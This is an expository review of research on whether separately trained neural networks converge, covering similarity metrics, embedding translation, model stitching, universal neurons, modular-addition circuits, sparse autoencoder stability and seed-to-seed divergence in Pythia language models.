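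One experiment tested whether missing information explains the disagreement by giving language models descriptions, up to 500 words long, of ImageNet photographs. It ranked all pairs of photographs by their distance in each model's representation, then correlated the rankings between models. The correlation between vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level between vision models. Within a single class of object, it reached 77 to 85 per cent. Longer descriptions raised the scores only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. Six language models given the same descriptions produced almost the same rankings within a class, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

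Vision and language models did share global structure in this test. Calibrated CKA between them reached 83 to 92 per cent of the level between vision models. CKA depends heavily on the few directions along which representations vary most, and the two kinds of model agreed best when Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three. Adding finer structure lowered the correlation between the models' distance rankings from 0.75 to 0.55. Vision and language models thus appear to share coarse structure but differ in the details. Some of the difference may come from missing information, since even a 500-word description leaves out much of a photograph.

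### Whether calibration removes real agreement

Shi and colleagues dispute the finding that global convergence largely disappears after calibration. After a random shuffle, they note, the average CKA score is exactly

√(p₁·p₂) / (n − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions along which each varies substantially. This chance level differs from layer to layer, whereas the chance level for neighbours is the same everywhere. When researchers calibrate a maximum over layers, the threshold follows the highest chance level in either network, even if the best match came from other layers.

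Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a highest chance level of 0.20, so its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.25. A larger model has a best score of 0.45 and a highest chance level of 0.35, so its calibrated score is (0.45 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.15. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls. If the layers that scored 0.45 had a chance level of 0.20, calibrating only those layers would give about 0.31, and the calibrated score would also rise with size.

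Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families, before and after calibrating the maximum:

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level, but disappeared or weakened sharply in families where the raw score did not. With the layers fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families.

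This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. There were only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA, too few to establish a trend. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would not. The sign of the trend could also depend on a routine step in preparing the activations, which makes it weak evidence in either direction. Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had, before scaling each vector to the same length. Without the clipping, the trend in the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score.

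### Shared relations and different distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure of which items are related with global measures that depend on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures differ both in being local or global and in whether they depend on distances. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. For n items, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

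This score rose with model capability and stayed above chance in all 204 pairs after calibration. You and colleagues conclude that models converge globally as well as locally on which items are related. They then reduced the credit for each shared link when the models disagreed about its length. If D₁ and D₂ are the two lengths, each scaled to its model's typical distances, the link counts for

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t).

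A small t makes the test strict. When one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the link keeps 91 per cent of its weight at t = 1, 39 per cent at t = 0.1, and almost nothing at t = 0.01. Across the model pairs, the average tree score kept 83 per cent of its original value at t = 1, 35 per cent at t = 0.1 and 5.5 per cent at t = 0.01. The neighbour score fell at nearly the same rate. Some fall is inevitable, because the formula can only lower scores. The rise with capability also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the fall itself.

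Shi and colleagues object that the tree is less global than it looks, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If a tree left out that link, adding it would create a loop containing a longer link from the same item. Removing the longer link would keep everything connected at a smaller total length, so the original tree was not the minimum. In their measurements, about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that agreement on these links grew with model size. The evidence for increasing global agreement therefore mostly reflects local agreement.

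Two models could also put all distances in the same order while one stretches some of them, which would be a fairly superficial difference. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting the vision model's distances to the language model's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that preserved their order. The curve explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than the line. The models therefore differ mostly in which things they place further apart.

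Shi and colleagues also prove a result about repeated training of a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. As in the two-weight model, many solutions fit equally well, and the starting weights determine which one gradient descent reaches. Two runs can therefore stretch their internal representations differently, and more data does not remove the difference. In simulations without a penalty on the size of the weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met the chosen standards for matching neighbours or distances at any finite sample size. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably once there were at least 4,096 training examples. But when they trained image networks on 250,000 images without the penalty, all 96 pairs met the standard for matching neighbours, contrary to their prediction.

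### Newer models and cleaner captions

Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would become more similar to vision models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, including many newer ones, on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a trend line to the older models and used it to predict how similar newer models that performed better would be to the vision model DINOv2. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, its predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average score for each one, because similarity had levelled off. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or a common-sense test. In the set of a million pairs, even the older models showed no trend at k = 10, though the trend returned when k was 1 per cent of the set.

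*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, by Julia Herbst and colleagues, argues in reply that poor captions hide the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's similarity to DINOv3 and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46. With detailed human-written captions from another collection, it was 0.66. It was still 0.59 when a language model shortened those captions to a tenth of their length, so the advantage did not come from length alone. The correlation was 0.73 for a science test but was not significant for school mathematics.

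Cleaner captions also raised the scores to more than 0.3, about double the 0.16 in the original experiment. These scores were higher than the score between CLIP's image and text networks, which were trained on matched pictures and captions. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their results address the claim that the trend has stopped, but not the claim that the agreement is coarse.

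### Translation without paired examples

Computing a similarity score requires showing both networks the same items. A harder test is to match two representations using only their geometry. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text encoders, networks that turn a passage into a single vector. They trained a system called vec2vec to translate between two encoders' vectors, using a million passages for one encoder and a million different passages for the other, so no passage had a vector in both sets.

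Vec2vec maps vectors from each encoder into a common space and out again. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while vec2vec learns to make them indistinguishable. Because a translator could produce realistic vectors with the wrong meanings, Jha and colleagues also required that a vector translated there and back return to its starting point, and that similarities between vectors survive translation. When they dropped either requirement in one test, the translations matched the right passages no better than chance.

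Each vec2vec translation was tested by finding its nearest neighbour among 8,192 real vectors from the other encoder. A random guess would pick the correct vector about once in 8,192 attempts. Three of the five encoders were based on BERT, an older language model, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs are poor evidence of independent convergence. In the 14 translation directions between encoders with different base models, untranslated vectors almost never matched, but vec2vec found the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

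Accuracy varied much more outside the training material, which came from Wikipedia. On medical records, it ranged from 1 to 60 per cent between encoders with different bases. For translation to or from CLIP's text vectors, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent, depending on the encoder. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several attempts.

*Mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got more reliable results with a simpler method. It groups each encoder's vectors into about 20 clusters, then matches clusters across the two spaces by comparing how similar the clusters within each space are to one another. It uses the matched clusters to pair passages roughly, fits a rotation to those pairs, and refines it step by step. With 60,000 sentences in total, it found the right match 96 to 100 per cent of the time for every pair of encoders, although for one pair some runs reached only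 about 90 per cent. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics chip for vec2vec.

A rotation preserves every distance, so Dar's success is evidence that these encoders share much of their global geometry, but the match is far from exact. After Dar removed each space's average vector, the cosine similarity between translated vectors and their targets averaged only 0.49 to 0.71, where 1 means they point the same way. That was close enough to pick out the right sentence from 8,192, but this is a sparse comparison set, and a collection of millions would contain many closer rivals. The encoders were also trained on similar tasks, since all of them learned to place texts with related meanings near one another.

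Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found common geometry in how models' representations affect their outputs. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They compared these directions for 1,456 words across 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated data. Pairs of models from different families scored 0.78 on average in their late layers, compared with 0.002 after the words were shuffled. The vectors that the models use to score words at the output gave 0.64 alone, so the earlier layers account for only part of the agreement.

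Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between two models on some words and used it to transfer the directions for other words. Adding a transferred direction to the second model's activations steered it towards the chosen word, with 92 per cent of the effect of the best linear map. The method also worked between language models and image classifiers trained without text. A rotated word direction raised the score of the corresponding object above almost all others, including for objects left out of the fitting. This test is easier than unpaired translation in that it uses matching words to fit the rotation. But it shows that the shared structure helps produce outputs, which a similarity score cannot show.

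### The agreement that remains

Separately trained vision and language models group things in broadly similar ways, far more than chance would predict, and no correction so far has removed that similarity. Nobody has shown that it extends to fine distinctions. Researchers haven't settled whether it keeps growing as models become more capable, because the result depends on the captions, the benchmark and how the activations are processed.

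Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models cannot show that they are converging on reality. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state usually responds to dogs but also responds to a horse in poor light, correlation alone does not determine whether it represents dogs or a broader category. Two models could share that state and make the same errors. The measurements are compatible with the more modest claim that large datasets lead models to similar useful structures.

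The evidence for convergence is much stronger for networks trained on the same kind of data. Their agreement persists when the comparison set contains millions of items, and a single rotation can recover much of the correspondence between text encoders with different architectures. Even so, scores of 0.35 to 0.62 mean that two such networks share only 35 to 62 per cent of an item's nearest neighbours.

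## Neurons, features and circuits that recur across seeds

Two networks can place the same inputs close together but use different computations to do so. To check whether the computations match, researchers look inside the networks for smaller working parts: neurons (another name for hidden units), features (directions in the activations that correspond to some property of the input) and circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out one computation). In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. If it is right, researchers who work out how one network does something can expect to find the same mechanism in others, rather than having to analyze each network from scratch.

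### Connecting one network's layers to another's

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's internal representation. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, extended it. It works as follows:

1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze their weights.
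2. Pass an image through the first few layers of B.
3. Feed the result through a small new layer, the stitch, into the remaining layers of A.
4. Train only the stitch, then measure the combined network's error on held-out images.

The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus A's own error. The stitch has to be weak, or it could learn the task itself. For most image networks, Bansal and colleagues used a layer that takes weighted sums of the activations at each position in the image but cannot combine neighbouring positions. As a check, they also stitched the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when the untrained part had many layers, so the stitch could not make up for the lack of training.

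Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy, at most about 3 percentage points at any layer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, early layers from networks trained without labels could replace those of a network trained with labels, lowering accuracy by up to 5 points. Stitching also improved a network trained on 10,000 images when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000.

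A successful stitch shows that B's layer contains the information A needs, in a form that a simple transformation can extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this precise by proving that training the stitch with the standard loss estimates how much usable information about the labels is in A's layer but not in B's. Information irrelevant to the labels doesn't count, so two layers can stitch perfectly and still differ in many other ways.

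A successful stitch also doesn't show that the two layers do the same job. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitches between small image networks could be accurate even when they joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of the other. If the image shows a dog, the first network may have largely classified it as one by the late layer. The stitch then only needs to produce some pattern that the receiving network turns into "dog", even if that network never produces the pattern itself. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that stitches work in a similar way.

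### Neurons that match

A stitch can mix neurons freely, so it cannot show whether individual neurons recur. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different seeds. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others.

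With so many candidates, a neuron's best match will correlate with it somewhat by chance. To account for this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after applying a random rotation to each layer of the other models, which replaces the layer's neurons with random mixtures of them but keeps nearly all of its information. A neuron's excess correlation is its average best correlation with real neurons minus its average best correlation with the mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary. A neuron with averages of 0.80 and 0.25, for example, would have an excess of 0.55 and count as universal.

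Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2. Universal neurons that had a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them. They tended to activate rarely and to have a clear meaning. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, another to medical text, and a third made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050.

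These models had the same architecture and training data, so larger changes to the setup would probably leave fewer matches. The low share of matching neurons is compatible with successful stitching, because two layers can hold the same information but divide it among their neurons differently. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appeared early and over 80 per cent were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

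*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for units shared by image networks with different purposes. It compares units in an image generator with units in other networks by where in an image they are active. Two units match if each is among the five units most similar to the other across 1,600 generated images. A Rosetta neuron is a set of units, one per network, that all match the same unit in the generator. Some respond to edges and others to faces. The matching rule picks the closest available units even if they are not very similar, so the number of Rosetta neurons cannot be compared with the share of universal neurons in GPT-2.

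*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identified Rosetta neurons in language models from different developers, including the trio of Pythia-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and OPT-13B. Some neurons therefore recur even when the training data and the details of the architecture differ.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks trained on arithmetic are simple enough for researchers to try to work out the whole computation. A favourite task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59. They describe two algorithms, both of which begin by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the number a goes at an angle of 30a degrees. The two algorithms then add 10 and 3 differently:

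| Step | Clock algorithm | Pizza algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Place 10 and 3 on the circle | (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) |
| Combine them | Multiply coordinates to get (0.87, 0.5) | Average to get (0.25, 0.07) |
| Angle of the result | 30° | 15° |
| Find the answer | 30° is the position of 1 | Double the angle to 30°, the position of 1 |

The clock algorithm adds the angles, 300° and 90°, by using the standard identities

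cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a·cos b + cos a·sin b.

These require multiplying one input by the other. The pizza algorithm avoids this by taking the point halfway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. For every pair of hours that adds up to 1, this point is on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, ignoring full turns. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices.

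A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which simple units compute easily. For the halfway point (x, y) = (0.25, 0.07), it calculates

|x| − |y| ≈ 0.18 and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ 0.09.

The point (0.18, 0.09) lies at about 27°, which is closer to the position of 1 than to that of any other hour. Trained networks use more complicated versions of this calculation.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 10 and 4 on a clock face, for example, is the centre, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the sum. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs far apart on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, it got 33 per cent of sums right, but with three circles it got 91 per cent.

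This weakness also helps to tell the algorithms apart. The clock algorithm gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(a + b − c), where the letters now stand for angles. The pizza algorithm's score is

|cos((a − b)/2)|·cos(a + b − c),

so its confidence in the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 0.26 for 10 + 3 but 0.97 for 6 + 7. In one network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in scores on each circle, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

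That network had no working attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in the input draws on the others. Attention makes multiplication possible. When Zhong and colleagues varied its strength across many runs, weak attention led to pizza networks and strong attention to clock networks. The boundary between them was fairly sharp and moved as the networks became wider. A choice in the training setup therefore largely determined which of the two a run learned. Many runs learned neither. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

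Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they re-examined two of the original trained networks, one of each kind. They studied all the neurons belonging to one circle as a group and found that their inputs formed the same flat disc in both networks, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A design that kept the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them learned a different shape, a torus.

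*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that both kinds of network use the same method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, for example about four apart, and the correct answer is the number that all the groups share. The networks still differ in the original measurements, where the supposed clock network's output scores depended much less on the distance between the inputs. Whether the two count as using the same circuit depends on how detailed the description is.

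### The same method built from different pieces

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested what changes when only the seed differs. Their networks learned to combine elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. One example is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five objects. Given two shuffles, a and b, the network must find the single shuffle c that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

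Chughtai and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this with matrices. The network assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle in such a way that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It then gives each candidate c a score equal to the sum of the diagonal entries of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score.

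The matrices can be assigned in several ways. The simplest uses single numbers, with 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. If a is even and b is odd, the product is −1, so the answer must be odd, which rules out only half of the candidates. Another, called the standard assignment, uses 4 × 4 matrices and can identify the answer exactly. Networks can also use several assignments at once and add up the scores.

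All the networks that Chughtai and colleagues examined, across seven groups and two architectures, used this algorithm, but different seeds led to different assignments. In 50 runs on the shuffles, networks most often learned the even–odd rule and the standard assignment. Other runs used different assignments or more than two. Networks consistently learned the even–odd rule first, but the order of the others varied. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share the same specific features and circuits.

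Researchers who have reverse-engineered networks trained on the same small task disagree even about which algorithm the networks share. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analysed networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects and found circuits based on subgroups instead. A subgroup is a smaller set of operations that always combine to give an operation in the same set, such as all the shuffles that leave the first object in place.

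### The same skill in different layers

Language models are too complicated to analyze this completely, but researchers can track some of their parts. A transformer's attention is divided into heads, each drawing on earlier words in its own way. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured this ability by how well distances between the model's representations of the word predicted people's ratings of how related its meanings were.

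Rivière and Trott followed nine runs of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, through 154 checkpoints. In every run the skill improved sharply at about the same time, and attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. In the main release of the model, disabling two such heads in layer 3 impaired the skill. They didn't repeat that test in the nine runs, so the heads' importance in those runs is inferred from where they attend.

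In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads more generally in 26 small GPT-style designs, with 50 runs of most designs and five runs of the largest. They matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another run, based on attention across 100 prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches across layers raised the scores only slightly, so shifts of heads from one layer to the next, as in Pythia-14M, explain little of the difference.

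Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which penalises large weights differently, made heads more similar across runs in the deeper designs while barely changing performance. The penalty in the two-weight model also reduced differences between seeds. The residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, was more similar across runs than the heads were. This suggests that different heads can together produce similar results. The comparison is rough, though, because Bali and colleagues used CKA for the residual stream but compared attention patterns for the heads.

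*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also reports both similarities and differences among four small language models trained from different seeds. Maps of their internal structure had very similar overall shapes, and all had a distinct region for spacing characters, but that region developed differently in two of the runs.

### When the measuring tool depends on the seed

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. It approximates an activation vector h as

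h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

where the d's are the directions in the dictionary and most of the z's are zero for any given input. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. They did this once with the weights that detect each feature and once with the directions that rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

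By this standard, two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30 per cent. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, an average of about 35 per cent of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Autoencoders with more features overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and an older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results.

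The language model was the same in every comparison, so all the disagreement came from the autoencoders. If autoencoders trained on two separately trained language models share 30 per cent of their features, the models may differ greatly, or the autoencoders may have divided up similar activations in different ways. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing how much two autoencoders agree when trained on the same model.

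Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the disagreement by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. An average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were smaller. Most features were either stable, reappearing nearly always, or unstable, reappearing almost never. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

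These unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in each run. Suppose one autoencoder represents a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular directions, while another uses the diagonal that is equally close to all three. The diagonal's cosine similarity with each direction is only 0.58, so it counts as unshared even though it lies within the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from arbitrary choices of direction within a region that all the autoencoders cover.

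Automated searches for circuits also give varying results on a single network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found with different variants of the same task. Each circuit also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeatedly searched five Pythia models under five input conditions. About 90 per cent of the connections specific to one condition turned up in only one of three searches, but 57 to 82 per cent of those common to all five conditions turned up in all three. The recurring core also reproduced most of the full circuit's effect on the correct answer, which makes it a better basis for comparing separately trained networks than the full circuit from any one search.

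## Language models pretrained from different seeds

Comparing language models by their outputs avoids much of this trouble with measuring tools. Two models with the same vocabulary assign probabilities to the same possible next tokens, so researchers can compare those probabilities directly. The main obstacle is the cost of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Few groups can afford to do it ten times.

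### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

PolyPythias extends Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. It has ten runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Every run used the same code, settings and 300 billion tokens of English documents, and trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. The software shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences, so each seed changed the sequences themselves as well as their order.

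Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on eight standard tests of language and reasoning was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size. They also trained small classifiers to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from each model's representations. These classifiers performed about equally well across seeds and improved at about the same points in training. The runs therefore encode similar information, though this test doesn't compare the geometry of their representations. An unwanted bias also appeared across seeds. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models suddenly began to strongly favor words such as "man" over words such as "woman".

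Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers to many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that spread their answers evenly over four options agree by chance on 25 per cent of questions, so a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak may mean only that all the models began by preferring the same wrong answers. The later κ of 0.5 implies that two models choose different answers on more than a third of questions, but models this small are often close to guessing, and some of those differences are probably between options they rated almost equally.

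### The two outlier runs

To find outliers, van der Wal and colleagues used the four tests on which every model beat chance. For each test and model size, they flagged any run whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten runs. They flagged only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights.

The rule is crude because it compares each run only with the others. If eight runs had the same score and the other two shared a lower one, those two would be exactly two standard deviations below the average, no matter how much lower they scored. But the two runs it flagged were also the only ones in which the training loss suddenly spiked.

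The weights of the two outlier runs also developed abnormally. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics such as the average size and spread of its weights, then fitted a statistical model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to earlier ones. They departed from the normal sequence long before their test scores dropped, but this didn't provide a usable early warning, because reliably predicting a run's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

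Training failed in these two runs, so they are not alternative solutions of equal quality. Two of the ten runs at the largest size failed and none of the forty at smaller sizes did, which is too few failures to tell whether they become more common with size. An outcome that occurs once in fifty runs would also usually not appear in a sample of ten.

### Measuring disagreement between seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to follow how alike the runs were throughout training. Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions. If one model gives each possible next token w the probability p(w) and the other gives it q(w), the divergence is

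KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w)·log[p(w)/q(w)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "sat" and "ran". After some passage of text, seed A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while seed B gives 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence from A to B is

0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

The measure is not symmetric, so from B to A it is 0.51. It is zero only when the two predictions are identical. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, then negated the result so that a higher number means greater similarity.

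KL divergence can reveal differences between models that a count of matching answers would miss. If one model gives "sat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, both would choose "sat", but the KL divergence between them is above zero.

### Growing apart while improving

Similarity between seeds did not simply rise during training. Fehlauer and colleagues distinguish four phases:

| Training steps | What the models predict | Similarity between seeds |
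|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Almost constant |
| 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, mostly ignoring context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Probabilities that begin to depend on context | Falls sharply |
| From 2,000 | Probabilities that depend more reliably on context | Rises slowly in the larger models |

In the third phase the models become less alike even though each one's predictions keep improving. The two-word vocabulary shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two equally common contexts. "Sat" follows the first 90 per cent of the time, and "ran" follows the second 90 per cent of the time. Models that have learned only the overall word frequencies give each word a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, so their predictions are identical and their average loss is 0.69. If model A then learns only the first context and model B only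 the second, the loss of each falls to 0.51, but the average divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.44. Once both have learned both contexts, their loss is 0.33 and they agree again. Fehlauer and colleagues did not test whether real runs differ because they learn things in a different order.

The last phase begins at about the time models get better at using distant context. Earlier researchers had linked that improvement to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may also make training more stable. The only evidence is that the timing coincides, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also changes around then. It rises from near zero at the start of training and peaks at around step 2,000. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this schedule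 may affect the phases they observed.

Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest barely reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they were at step 0, when all the models gave every token nearly equal probability. These results may understate the trend with size, because one of the five seeds, seed 3, produced one of the two failed runs at 410 million weights, and that run is in four of the ten possible pairs.

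Convergence also depended on the word. Models trained from different seeds became more alike on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "she", but much less so on nouns, adjectives and verbs. On rare tokens they ended up less alike than before training. A regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size supported these results. Average similarity over ordinary text therefore mostly reflects the words on which the models are most alike, and is less informative about names and technical terms.

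The same broad pattern appeared when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It also appeared in repeated training runs of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, although the released BERT checkpoints begin too late to show the first two phases.

### How early runs part ways

In their copying experiments, Kwok and colleagues tested when small changes to a network's weights lead two copies to different solutions. They blended the copies' weights in varying proportions and measured the greatest rise in loss, called the loss barrier. In a small image network, changing the weights by 0.01 per cent of their scale at the very start of training produced large barriers. The same change made 0.5 per cent of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10 per cent of the starting scale had any effect.

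Reordering one copy's units to match the other's did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions, though a better matching method might still find a correspondence. A wider, shallower network and a slower start to training each reduced the sensitivity, but even together they did not remove it.

For a Pythia model, 0.5 per cent of training is about step 700, in the middle of the phase of sharp divergence. The match may be a coincidence, because Kwok and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning, where an already pretrained model is trained further.

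Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, ran a related experiment during pretraining. They trained small models that read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, copied them partway, and gave each copy the remaining text in a different order. For comparison, they also trained models that were separate from the start. They measured disagreement by pooling the models' predictions and averaging the KL divergence from the pool to each model. If the copies shared the first b of T bytes of training, the share of the disagreement that disappeared was roughly

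0.857·(b/T)^0.445.

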